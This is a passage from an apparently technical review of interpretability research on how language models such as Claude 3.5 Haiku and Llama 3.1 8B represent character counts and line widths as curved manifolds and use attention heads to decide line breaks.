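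The ranges get wider towards the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Brains also represent numbers with cells whose ranges widen as the numbers grow. The researchers draw this parallel without claiming that the mechanisms are the same.

### A curve in six dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues also examined the count without the dictionary, by averaging Haiku's residual stream at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and calculating the principal components of the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. The averages form a helix-like curve when plotted along the first three components and a more complicated twist when plotted along the other three.

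They then rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone and averaged them again. This produced almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the directions of the ten features. Ten features can represent 150 points because each point is a blend of the two or three nearest features.

The linear probe that predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 would not have revealed any of this. Suppose 150 points are evenly spaced around half a circle. No three of them lie on a straight line, yet a linear probe can predict each point's number from its horizontal coordinate with the same R² as in Haiku. If the count lay on a line, the average vectors would stay close to that line, but Haiku's spread over six dimensions.

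The count is also less precise than the high R² suggests. Gurnee and colleagues trained another set of probes to pick one count out of 150, and the probes' typical error after layer 1 was 5 characters. In the aluminum prompt, a difference of one character determines whether the word fits. The next layers sharpen the representation, making each count look like fewer of its neighbours.

Gupta and colleagues objected to a continuous weekday ring because the positions between the days mean little. This objection is weaker for character counts, because ordinary text produces every count along the curve, and with errors of about 5 characters the activations for neighbouring counts must overlap. However, Gurnee and colleagues drew the curve through averages and did not measure how sensitive the model is to positions between them, whereas Gupta and colleagues did measure this for weekdays.

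### Changing the count inside the model

Deleting the subspace that represents the character count hurt Haiku's predictions mainly at line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues think it unlikely that the deletion also removed many unrelated features. The count is active at nearly every token, which makes it harder for other features to share its subspace. The narrow effect also supports their view, since losing many unrelated features should have hurt other predictions too.

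A second experiment replaced the count with a different one. At the end of the aluminum prompt, they changed the activation **h** to

**h** − **μ**₄₂ + **μ**_*c*

where **μ**₄₂ is the average activation at a count of 42 and **μ**_*c* is the average at the new count *c*. If Haiku uses this representation, a low enough *c* should make "aluminum" seem to fit and a line break unlikely. They made the change in three neighbouring early layers and at two tokens, "also" and "called", because the attribution graph showed that the model used the counts at both. To keep the two consistent, they gave "also" a count 6 lower than the one for "called".

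Changing only the part of the activation inside the six-dimensional subspace was enough to control whether Haiku broke the line. This is better evidence than the deletion because it shows that the subspace carries a particular value that later layers use. But it doesn't fully separate character count from related quantities, because the average activation at a count of 20 also reflects whatever else is typical of that point in a line, such as having about five tokens before it. The way the model computes the count is the best evidence that it measures characters and not just tokens.

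### How attention can add up lengths

The computation starts with the length of each token. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the starting vectors of the tokens of each length from 1 to 14 characters. Three principal components captured 70% of the variation between these averages. The averages lie roughly on a circle in the first two components and move up and down in the third. The model has therefore learned the lengths of its tokens even though it never receives their letters. The dictionary also contains features for short, medium and long tokens, but some common tokens activate none of them.

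The model next has to add up the lengths of all the tokens since the last line break. This is awkward for an attention head because its attention weights always sum to one. A head that attends equally to all these tokens computes their average length, which is about the same for a short line as for a long one.

The line break offers a way around this problem. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simplified head that gives each token since the break a fixed small share of attention, α, and leaves the rest on the break itself. The head copies nothing from the break. From every other token it copies a vector in one fixed direction, with a length proportional to the token's number of characters. The length of the head's total output is then

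α × (characters since the break)

In "Four score and seven years ago our", with one token per word and α = 0.05, the seven tokens receive 0.35 of the attention and the line break receives the other 0.65. The tokens have 34 characters including spaces, so the output is 0.05 × 34 = 1.7. Another token of six characters would raise it to 2.0. The output grows with the line instead of settling at an average because the line break receives whatever attention the tokens don't. At 0.05 per token, the head can count up to 20 tokens before no attention is left for the line break.

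Haiku's heads also use the last line break as a default target, but they divide the counting differently. Each head attends almost only to the break for the first few tokens of the line, then shifts its attention to recent tokens at a different point from the other heads. The amount of attention still on the break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line has.

The heads convert tokens to characters by assuming about four characters per token (the true average is about 4.5). If a head attends to the break for *s* tokens and then spreads its attention over up to *r* recent tokens, Gurnee and colleagues summarise its output as follows:

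- With all attention on the break, it favours counts around 4*s*.
- With no attention on the break, it favours counts around 4(*s* + *r*).
- If the recent tokens are longer than average, it shifts towards higher counts, and if they are shorter, towards lower ones.

### One head on one line

One of these heads is head 1 in layer 0, the model's first layer. It attends to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the break, its output points along the directions for counts of 5 to 20 characters and against those for 30 to 80. This is a reasonable estimate, because three tokens take up about 15 characters on average.

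Once the head no longer attends to the line break, the line must have about eight tokens, and the head's output points to a count of 40. The head then corrects for token length. Tokens of fewer than four characters shift its output towards counts of 10 to 35 and away from counts above 40, and tokens of five or more characters do the opposite. While the head attends to both the break and the recent tokens, its output blends these two estimates.

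The table applies this description to the last line of the aluminum prompt, assuming that the line has eight tokens.

| Token | Characters, with any space | True count | Main target of attention | Counts the head favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| element | 7 | 7 | Line break | 5 to 20 |
| with | 5 | 12 | Line break | 5 to 20 |
| atomic | 7 | 19 | Line break | 5 to 20 |
| number | 7 | 26 | Line break | 5 to 20 |
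| 13 | 3 | 29 | Break and recent tokens | A blend of low counts and 40 |
| , | 1 | 30 | Break and recent tokens | A blend of low counts and 40 |
| also | 5 | 35 | Break and recent tokens | A blend of low counts and 40 |
| called | 7 | 42 | Recent tokens | About 40, adjusted upwards |

At "called", six of the eight tokens have at least five characters, so on balance the correction raises the estimate above 40, towards the true count of 42. At "number", the same head's estimate is too low because the head has not yet shifted its attention. It also can't distinguish a line of 8 tokens from one of 15, since it doesn't attend to the line break in either case. Heads that shift earlier or later have to cover these cases.

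Together, the five most important heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in layer 1 repeat the procedure, but they can also use layer 0's estimate. Using eleven heads from both layers raises the R² to 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this analysis because the attention heads affect the count about four times as much.

Each head follows a rule of thumb similar to those Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B's arithmetic. But the rules all estimate the same sum, and the heads in layer 1 refine the output of those in layer 0, so the procedure is more organised than a collection of unrelated rules. The length corrections matter for interpreting the substitution experiment, because a model that counted only tokens would not need them.

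This account of what the heads do comes mainly from their weights and attention patterns. Gurnee and colleagues did not report switching off the heads one at a time, so the causal evidence is weaker for the individual steps than for the subspace that holds the final count.

### Straight outputs that sum to a curve

Gurnee and colleagues plotted the output of each layer-0 head at different character counts, and the points for a single head lay almost on a straight line. This happens because the head's attention moves from the line break to recent tokens as the line of text grows. Its output therefore moves from the vector it copies from the break towards the vector it copies from a typical token, and every mixture of the two lies on the straight line between them. Differences in token length make the path only slightly more complicated.

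A sum of such outputs can still bend. Suppose one head's output moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) during the first four tokens, and another's moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1) during the next four. Their sum moves right and then up. If the second head starts before the first one finishes, the corner is rounded. With more heads and more dimensions, the path can twist several times, as the character-count curve does.

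The heads in layer 1 read vectors that already lie on a curve, so each head's output can be curved too. Adding these outputs together gives the count a more complex shape and makes nearby values easier to tell apart. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model needs several heads because no single head's output varies enough to produce the whole curve.

### The count in open-weight models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same curve in open-weight models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, and trained linear probes at every layer to predict the character count.

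| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best R² for the count | Layer of best R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 3 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 | 94% |

GPT-2 did much worse. Its four sizes predicted only 12% to 20% of the line breaks, and its best reported R² was 0.36. Even the largest version, GPT-2 XL, was far behind the much smaller Pythia-410m, so size doesn't explain the difference. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the models' training data contained different amounts of text with fixed line widths.

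The stronger models had smooth curves, and the dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B contained features with peaks at particular counts, as in Haiku. But three components captured almost all the variance, whereas Haiku's curve needed six, and the count was never easiest to read in the first two layers. Part of the difference may come from the test. Every line had the same width, so the characters used and the characters remaining always added up to 150. A probe for one would therefore succeed even if the model represented only the other. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by varying the width.

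The layers where character counts form the clearest shape on a plot may not be the ones where the model depends on the count most. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that the counts in Gemma 3 4B form a smooth spiral at layers 18 and 22, while in early layers they look more like a line with one end compressed. Yet the subspace that represents the counts has a stronger causal effect on line breaking in layers 0 to 5.

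*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a helix-like curve for the character count at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B and uses an idealised helix as a target for further training. Gurnee and colleagues found similar curves for row and column numbers in tables. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports them for positions within random strings in Llama 3.1 70B.

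### Ten features or one curve

The ten features and the curve describe the same representation. The model's estimate of the count can be written as a list of the ten features' activities, most of them zero, or as the point on the curve nearest to the current activation. In the curve description, the size of the activation within the subspace indicates the model's confidence.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the feature-based description is true but needlessly complicated, and they call the extra complication a "complexity tax". If ten features represent the character count and another ten represent the line width, comparing the two could involve 100 connections between pairs of features, each of which explains little by itself. In terms of curves, the same comparison is a rotation that aligns one curve with the other.

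Yet they needed the features to find the curve. They had made little progress with probes and patching alone, because they did not know which quantities to look for. Some of their early probes targeted a mixture of the current position and the line width, which the model represents separately. They also did not expect the width to appear only at line breaks, and began with probes designed for a straight line. The attribution graph showed them which quantities to look for and where.

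At first, dozens of the features seemed to be vaguely about line breaks. The researchers could tell them apart only after plotting their activity on text with known line widths. Sinii and Balagansky similarly found that automatically generated labels for such features often missed their role in counting. Plotting solves this problem only if researchers already know which quantity to plot against, which is easy for character counts but much harder for concepts without an obvious scale.

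### When a dictionary splits a curve

A dictionary that represents a curve with many features may have fewer left for everything else. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* treats this as a problem of dividing a budget. A dictionary of *N* features assigns *n*ᵢ of them to property *i* of the input so as to minimise

Σ *p*ᵢ *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is how often property *i* occurs and *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ) is the error that remains when *n*ᵢ features represent it. One feature is enough for a property that is either present or absent. For a curve, each additional feature may reduce the error slightly, and if the curve is common, this can help more than giving a rare property its first feature.

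Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common property falls as *i*^−(1+α), and the error on a property falls as *n*^−β when the dictionary uses *n* features for it. If β is larger than α, the number of properties the dictionary finds grows in proportion to its size, *N*. If β is smaller, the number grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about five times as many properties. In one simulation with a single very common curve, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million properties.

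The paper doesn't settle whether real dictionaries behave this way, but its best evidence suggests they may not. Dictionaries kept dividing artificial shapes more finely when all the points were the same distance from the centre, but stopped improving after about two features per dimension when the distance also varied. Real features vary in strength, as the cone-shaped weekday representations show.

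Haiku's count also fits the more optimistic view. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found features with very similar ranges in each, so the larger ones did not keep dividing the curve more finely. They suggest that the start of the line gives the features a natural anchor. But they also found some features split in another way. Three covered roughly the same counts, from about 20 to 45, but one was active at all line widths, another mainly in wide lines and the third mainly near the end of a line.

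Bhalla and colleagues found a less clear pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a curve. In capture, a small group of features spans the curve's subspace and is active at every point. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the curve, with almost no overlap. In dilution, many features overlap and no small group accounts for the curve.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 and measured how well a growing number of features could rebuild each curve. The fit kept improving even when the number of features was well above the number of dimensions the curve occupies, which is a sign of dilution. For calendar years, some features were active every ten years, on years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade. This resembles the short and long periods of the number helix,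 although they did not test for a helix.

If a dictionary has split a curve, researchers need a way to find the pieces. Engels and colleagues grouped features that point in similar directions, but Bhalla and colleagues show that this can fail, because features for distant parts of one curve may point in very different directions. They looked at which features are active together, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

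*p*(**s**) ∝ exp( Σ *J*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ )

Each *s*ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it is not. The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how often the feature is active overall. The number *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features.

A strongly positive or strongly negative value suggests that two features belong to the same curve. In Haiku, for example, the features for short and long counts should exclude each other, because a token has only one character count. In Llama, the method recovered curves for temperature and colour without any labels. It also found a curve that the researchers had not looked for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The researchers still regard the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several unrelated concepts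 make the groups less distinct.

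## Deciding whether the next word fits on the line

In the aluminum prompt, Haiku has used 42 of the line's 50 characters, so 8 remain. The likely continuation, "aluminum.", needs 10 characters, including the space before it and the full stop. The model needs both the line width and the current character count to determine that it doesn't fit.

The prompt never states the line limit. The two lines before the last one have 49 and 47 characters. The limit must be between 49 and 52, because the next word, "the", would have brought the 49-character line to 53. At a limit of 52, "aluminum." would just fit, but Haiku still gives a line break a probability of 0.79.

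### Rotating the count onto the width

Haiku represents the length of each line at the line break that ends it. Gurnee and colleagues found features there that respond to the number of characters since the previous break. Like the character count, this length is represented along a curve, so an attention head at "called" can compare the count at its own position with the length at an earlier line break.

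The researchers call heads of this kind boundary heads. They found one by looking for the pairs of features that contributed most to its attention. The top feature at the line break represented a previous line of 40 to 60 characters, and the top feature at the current token represented a character count of 35 to 50.

To see how the head compares the character count with the line width, the researchers trained 150 probes for line width, one per value, as they had done for the count. Each probe is a direction in the residual stream. They multiplied the count directions by the head's query matrix and the width directions by its key matrix, then measured the cosine similarity of every pair. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

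| Where the directions are compared | Most similar pairs | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Count equal to width | About 0.25 |
| Inside the boundary head | Count slightly below width | About 1 |
| Inside a random head in the same layer | Almost no pattern | Not reported |

In the residual stream, the curves for character count and line width lie mostly in different directions. The boundary head aligns them and shifts one along the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the line break when the line is nearly full.

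To see how this can work for every width, suppose that 150 characters make one full turn of a single circle, or 2.4° per character. A count of 42 is then at 100.8° and a width of 50 is at 120°. A head that rotates all counts forwards by 19.2° gives this pair the highest possible score. It gives the same score to a count of 92 and a width of 100, because that pair also leaves 8 characters.

On one circle, however, the score would fall too slowly to be useful. With 20 characters remaining instead of 8, it would still be 0.88 of the maximum. Haiku's curve has extra bends that make the score fall faster away from the match. These bends also create small peaks in similarity farther from the match, but the step that turns scores into shares of attention greatly reduces their effect.

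The head also works with separators other than an ordinary line break, such as a double line break or a vertical bar. Its QK part matches the lengths, while its OV part copies the type of separator.

### Why a straight line would not be enough

If Haiku stored the count and the width on straight lines, the head's score would multiply the two numbers. A count of 42 and a width of 50 give 2,100, as do a count of 21 and a width of 100. The head could not distinguish these two cases, even though the first line has 8 characters left and the second has 79.

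Adding a constant coordinate to both vectors makes a better score possible, the count minus the width, which would be −8 for the first line and −79 for the second. This score would still rise steadily as the line filled up, without peaking at any particular distance, but a head could in principle compare it with a threshold.

The greater problem is that large numbers on a line become hard to tell apart once the model rescales its vectors. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the whole line then spans an angle of at most 180°, which leaves little more than 1° on average for each of 150 counts.

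### Several heads measure the remaining space

A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space. Gurnee and colleagues studied three of these heads in one layer. The first gives similar outputs with 5 characters remaining as with 17. The other two rotate the curves by different amounts, so their attention to the line break peaks at different distances from the end of the line.

| Boundary head | Remaining characters over which its output changes most |
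|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0 to 10, and 15 to 20 |
| Head 1 | 10 to 20 |
| Head 2 | 5 to 15 |

With 8 characters remaining in the aluminum prompt, a small change in the remaining space has a large effect on the outputs of heads 0 and 2. Head 1 helps rule out 17.

Each head's output moves almost along a straight line, as the outputs of the early counting heads do. Because the three outputs move in different directions and at different times, their sum traces a two-dimensional curve, and the values for the number of characters remaining are spaced fairly evenly along it. Two principal components capture 92% of the variation. This curve needs fewer dimensions than the one for the character count because it covers a smaller range, here fewer than 40 characters.

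After finding the first boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted others, since one head could not produce the curve. The successful prediction is good evidence for the geometric account. Similar groups of about three heads appear in several layers.

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, the researchers repeated the deletion and substitution experiments from the character count. Deleting the two-dimensional subspace again had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. The line had 8 characters remaining and "aluminum." needs ten, so substituting a large enough value for the 8 should make the word fit. Changing the value did control whether Haiku predicted a line break.

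The substitution shows that later layers use an estimate of the remaining space. It provides less specific evidence about the heads that produce this estimate, because the researchers did not report switching off individual boundary heads. They inferred each head's role from its weights and from how its attention and output change as a line fills up.

### One flat boundary between fitting and breaking

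Haiku still has to combine the remaining space with the length of the next word. The most influential feature in the attribution graph activates when the next word would run past the end of the line. Its two largest inputs are a feature that promotes "aluminum" and one that detects the approaching boundary. It raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features do the opposite when the next word only just fits.

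To find the geometry behind this step, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations about 90% of the way through the model. They took one average for each number of characters remaining on the line and one for each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and neither set curved much.

One can therefore plot the remaining space on a horizontal axis and the length of the next word on a vertical one. "Aluminum." is at (8, 10) and doesn't fit, because it needs ten characters and the line has room for only eight. If the element is tin, "tin." needs five characters, so it is at (8, 5) and fits. The straight line where the two values are equal separates words that fit from words that don't. In a space with more dimensions, the boundary is a flat surface.

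This works because the model's vector contains the sum of the two representations, and their perpendicular directions keep the two values separate. If both lengths pointed in the same direction, 8 characters left and 10 needed would give the same total as 13 left and 5 needed. If they pointed in opposite directions, the sum would represent the difference between them, so the model could still compare the lengths but would lose the value of each.

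The researchers used the boundary to predict whether the next token in real text should be a line break, with an AUC of 0.91. Given one randomly chosen place that needs a break and one that doesn't, the boundary scores the first higher 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors come from reducing the activations to three dimensions, and others from Haiku predicting a different next word from the one in the text.

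This is good evidence that the information is in a convenient form, but weaker evidence about how Haiku decides. The researchers changed the model's internal representation of the remaining space, but did not report moving activations across this final boundary. Haiku could also have made the decision some other way in the many earlier layers.

Haiku doesn't seem to make the best use of its predictions, either. Suppose it gives "aluminum" a probability of 60% and several shorter words the other 40%. An ideal method would move the probability of every word that doesn't fit to the line break and leave the rest unchanged. The researchers compared Haiku's predictions for a prompt with and without its line breaks, and the differences didn't follow this pattern. Haiku appears to rely mainly on its most likely next word, although some of the features that promote or prevent a break also make long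 tokens less likely in general.

After Haiku breaks a line, it can use the leftover space as a clue to the next word. If eight characters were left, the next word must have at least eight letters, because a shorter one would have fit, along with the space before it. This rules out "tin" but allows "aluminum", which has exactly eight letters. Gurnee and colleagues found features on line breaks that represent how much space the previous line left unused.

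### Unanswered questions about widths and long words

The account doesn't explain how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest, which would be 49 characters for the two lines before the aluminum line, or an average weighted toward recent lines, which would be about 48. Either would leave too little room for "aluminum.", so this example can't distinguish them. The longest line is the better guide in text with a fixed limit, but an average would adapt faster if the width changed.

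Words made of several tokens are another problem. A model might split "electroluminescence" into "electro" and "luminescence". The first token could fit on the line when the whole word doesn't, so comparing the remaining space with the next token's length would give the wrong answer. Gurnee and colleagues say the flat boundary must be only part of the mechanism for such words.

They also did not study how Haiku handles uncertainty in its count, several plausible next words of different lengths, or text such as web links that follows special rules for line breaks. The mechanism they describe covers the simplest version of the task well, but it doesn't cover all of text wrapping.

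### Inserted characters that disrupt the count

To look for weaknesses, the researchers examined how the character-counting heads behave in other kinds of text. Some of these heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in records of code changes they sometimes attend to the characters "@@" instead. In these records, "@@" marks the start of a description of where a change occurs, so it can make sense to count from there rather than from the line break.

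This suggested that "@@" might disturb the count in ordinary prose, so the researchers inserted it into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads then divided their attention between the previous line break and "@@", and Haiku no longer made the correct prediction. Gurnee and colleagues call such cases "visual illusions", by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter.

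They repeated the test with 180 different pairs of characters, half of which repeated a single character. Most pairs moderately reduced the probability of a line break from its original 0.79, and the break usually remained the top prediction. A few, including ">>", "}}" and "@@", reduced it much more. Most of these are used in code or to separate pieces of text. Pairs that drew more attention away from the usual target tended to reduce the probability of a line break more.

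The correlation alone doesn't prove that distraction caused the errors. Code symbols could also make Haiku less confident that the text is fixed-width prose, which would make a line break less likely even if the count were correct.

A second test supports the explanation that Haiku miscounts. The researchers asked Haiku which of two pieces of text was shorter, and inserting "@@" into one of them could change its answer, regardless of the order of the options. When the text after "@@" was longer than the other option, Haiku chose the other option as shorter, as it would if it measured only the text after "@@".

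The illusions show that the heads can compare lengths correctly and still produce the wrong answer because they start measuring in the wrong place. Their starting point depends on cues that were useful in the training data, and a cue that works in one kind of text can cause errors in another. Understanding the mechanism helped the researchers find this failure, which they probably would not have guessed from the model's ordinary behavior.

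### Countdown heads in a larger open-weight model

No comparable study of line breaking in a newer commercial model appears to have been published by early December 2026. Gurnee and colleagues published attribution graphs of one line-breaking prompt for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, but did not analyse them. Dunefsky and colleagues found the closest match to the boundary heads while studying Llama 3.1 70B on related tasks.

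The model first had to write sentences of a set length, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets below 11 words, it almost always wrote exactly the number requested. For a target of 24 words, its median error was less than four words.

Three heads in layer 18, which the researchers call countdown heads, read the target length from the prompt as the model writes the sentence. One has its largest output fairly early, another starts to respond around the middle, and the third responds most just before the end. Their combined output grows smoothly as the sentence nears the target length.

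Llama can also infer a target length that the prompt doesn't state. In another experiment, Dunefsky and colleagues used prompts with two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, followed by a third. They replaced the activations at the end of the first two strings with activations from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. Llama then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, almost as accurately as if the prompt had contained the shorter strings. The marks that close the strings therefore hold the target length, much as line breaks hold the width in Haiku.

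Inside the countdown heads, the target length and the current position lie on similar curves. In two of the heads, each position is most similar to a target of about the same length. The third matches early positions with longer targets, so it responds sooner. The heads differ in their offsets, like Haiku's boundary heads. The similarity between the curves also falls and then rises slightly with distance from the match.

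The result makes it unlikely that the mechanism is unique to Haiku, but it isn't a full replication. Two of the three researchers had worked on the Haiku study, and the team tested different tasks. They identified the heads by the size of their outputs and did not report switching them off. The random-string experiment replaced everything at the closing marks, so it shows where the length is stored but not that the model reads it only through these heads.

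To find other uses for the heads, the researchers built probes from the outputs of the attention layer that contains them and ran the probes on ordinary documents and conversations. The probes responded near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences of equal length, cells in text tables, and the 64-character codes that computers use to identify files. The researchers chose these examples by hand, so the examples show that the heads are active in many kinds of text but not how often the model depends on that activity.

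### Line breaking in smaller models

In open-weight models, Sinii and Balagansky measured how regularly the character-count curve turns in its first two principal components, but they did not look for boundary heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, 99% of steps from one count to the next went in the same direction, compared with 98% in Qwen3-8B, 80% in Gemma 2 9B and 58% in GPT-2. In the first three models, the curve completes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character line width. Sinii and Balagansky tested only that width, so the experiment can't show whether the period depends on line width.

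The count can be hard to extract even from models that do the task well. The Gemma 3 models predicted 64% to 75% of line breaks, but the best probe for the count in Gemma 3 4B had an R² of only 0.49. The model may represent the count in a form that a linear probe misses, or it may rely more on another quantity, such as the remaining space.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* tests Llama 3.1 8B on a harder version of the task, with line widths of up to 300 characters. The model's line breaks were off by an average of 13.5 characters. The error was larger on wide lines, and it averaged 32.9 characters when the model had only one to three earlier lines to learn from. Removing the three main directions of the character count at layer 5 made the errors much larger, while removing three random directions had little effect. This is direct evidence that an open-weight model uses the count to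 break lines.

The researchers then tried to improve Llama by training a small set of additional weights. One version learned from correct line breaks. The other learned only to move its character counts closer to an ideal helix, without seeing any correct answers. The table shows the average error and how closely the counts fit that helix.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Average error in characters | Fit to the ideal helix (R²) |
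|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on correct line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained only on the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Training on the shape almost halved the error, which supports the idea that the count matters. But the version with the best line breaks had only a slightly cleaner helix than the original. Copying the helix coordinates from either trained version into the original reduced its error only to 12.9. Copying a different small subspace, or activations from later layers, recovered much more of the improvement.

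A clean helix is therefore not enough to make Llama good at this task. Training must also have improved something outside the helix's three dimensions, perhaps the representation of the line width or the comparison between the width and the character count. This is consistent with the substitution experiments in Haiku, which changed the count to a different value rather than making a noisy count more accurate.

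### Brackets, indentation and tables

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar geometry in other ordered quantities. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-4B on how deeply brackets are nested, how far code is indented, and the row and column of a table cell. They also tested the order of magnitude of numbers in ordinary text, such as tens or thousands.

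An attention head's "twist score" measures how much its query matrix rearranges the average activations for a quantity. The score is 1 minus the correlation between the distances separating these averages before the head multiplies them by the matrix and the distances separating them afterward.

| Quantity | Components for 90% of the variance | Highest twist score, Gemma models | Highest twist score, Qwen3-4B |
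|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 0.03 and 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Table column | 1 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Table row | 1 to 4 | 0.22 and 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Indentation | 2 to 3 | 0.21 and 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Order of magnitude | 4 to 5 | 0.21 and 0.29 | 0.72 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that quantities a model can determine from the current token form simple one-dimensional shapes, while those that depend on more context need more dimensions. In Qwen3-4B, the attention heads that most rearranged the indentation levels kept them roughly in order, but those that most rearranged the orders of magnitude did not. The averages for orders of magnitude formed no orderly curve in any of the models.

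But the twist score is a poor test for boundary heads. A pure rotation leaves the distances between points unchanged, so a head that only rotated a curve would score zero. The score also leaves out the key matrix, even though a boundary head works by aligning the queries for one quantity with the keys for another. The high scores in Qwen3-4B and the low scores in the Gemma models therefore don't show whether these models have boundary heads.

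The simple shape for bracket depth may also reveal little about depth itself, because one component could capture most of the variation just by separating text outside brackets from text inside them. In Gemma 2 2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only depth 0 stood clearly apart. The depth probes were right only 53% to 57% of the time on new examples, after scoring at least 99% on their training examples.

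Bassi and Tomar also swapped the three main directions for each quantity between tokens with different values. In Gemma 2 2B, this cut the indentation probe's accuracy from 93% to 43%, while swapping random directions made almost no difference. The result shows that the probe finds its information in those three directions. Unlike the line-breaking experiments on Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, it doesn't test whether the model's own predictions depend on them, as the researchers acknowledge.

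## Why circles, helices and rippled curves form

Language models represent months, integers and character counts as curves that bend through a few dimensions. One possible reason is that models have limited room, and a bent curve can fit many distinguishable points into a small space. Another is that the statistics of text already contain these shapes, so a model learns them whether or not they are useful. A shape can also form because the model's computations require it. These explanations can overlap, but only the last implies that the model uses the shape.

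### Ripples from lack of room

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the similarity between the vectors for two character counts falls below zero as the counts move apart, then rises above it again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, a term from signal processing for the oscillation around a sharp peak. The pattern appears in the average activations, the probe directions and the directions of the ten dictionary features.

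In a toy model that explains these shapes, 150 points form a closed loop, and each point's vector should be similar to those of its near neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. These ideal similarities form a matrix with a row and a column for each point. With 150 dimensions, the vectors can match the matrix exactly. With fewer, the closest match comes from the matrix's eigenvectors, which are vectors that the matrix stretches without turning. The amount of stretching is called the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues account for most of the matrix, so the closest match in five dimensions uses the top five.

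Every row of this matrix is the same pattern, shifted by one place, so the eigenvectors are waves around the loop. The top five are a constant, a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle, and a cosine and a sine that complete two. If only very close neighbours should be similar, the five have nearly equal weight, and the similarity of two points separated by an angle θ is about

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

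| Steps apart (of 150) | Angle θ | Ideal similarity | Similarity in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 72° | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 108° | 0 | −0.25 |
| 60 | 144° | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 180° | 0 | 0.20 |

A few slow waves cannot add up to a narrow peak with flat surroundings. Faster waves would narrow the peak, but each one needs two more dimensions. The waves that complete two cycles also make the loop bend up and down, which appears as rippling in three-dimensional plots.

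Gurnee and colleagues got similar ripples from a simulation that assumed no waves. They placed 100 points on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted the six points on either side of it in the sequence and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, and the similarities between them showed two rings. Giving the points more dimensions or narrowing the range of attraction made the curve bend more. In three dimensions, the curve looked like the seam of a baseball.

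In Haiku's early layers, the count becomes more precise from one layer to the next and the rings around the peak get higher, as this account predicts.

But lack of room doesn't fully explain why the curve is so regular. Haiku's boundary heads use a single fixed matrix to slide the curve along itself. The tightly bent curves from the simulation generally don't allow this, but the toy model's curve does, because moving every point one place along turns each wave by a fixed angle. Haiku's curve is close to this ideal, since waves capture at most 10% less of its variation than the same number of principal components, which capture as much as possible. The need to compare counts with widths could have favoured such a curve, though the experiments don't test this.

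Both models also assume that neighbouring values should have similar vectors. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) suggests another reason for a curve to use extra dimensions. The next layer takes weighted sums of a vector's coordinates. If the only coordinate is a value *z* between 0 and 1, a weighted sum can rise or fall with *z* but can't peak in the middle. Adding *z*² as a coordinate allows the sum *z* − *z*², which peaks at 0.5. A curve that bends through more dimensions therefore lets later layers compute more functions of the same quantity in one step.

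### How word pairs produce a circle

"January" appears near "February" in text more often than it appears near "August". Karkada and colleagues show that such differences are enough to produce a circle. They begin with word-embedding models such as word2vec, which are much simpler than language models and give each word one fixed vector. These models learn from how often pairs of words appear close together. For each pair, the relevant score is approximately

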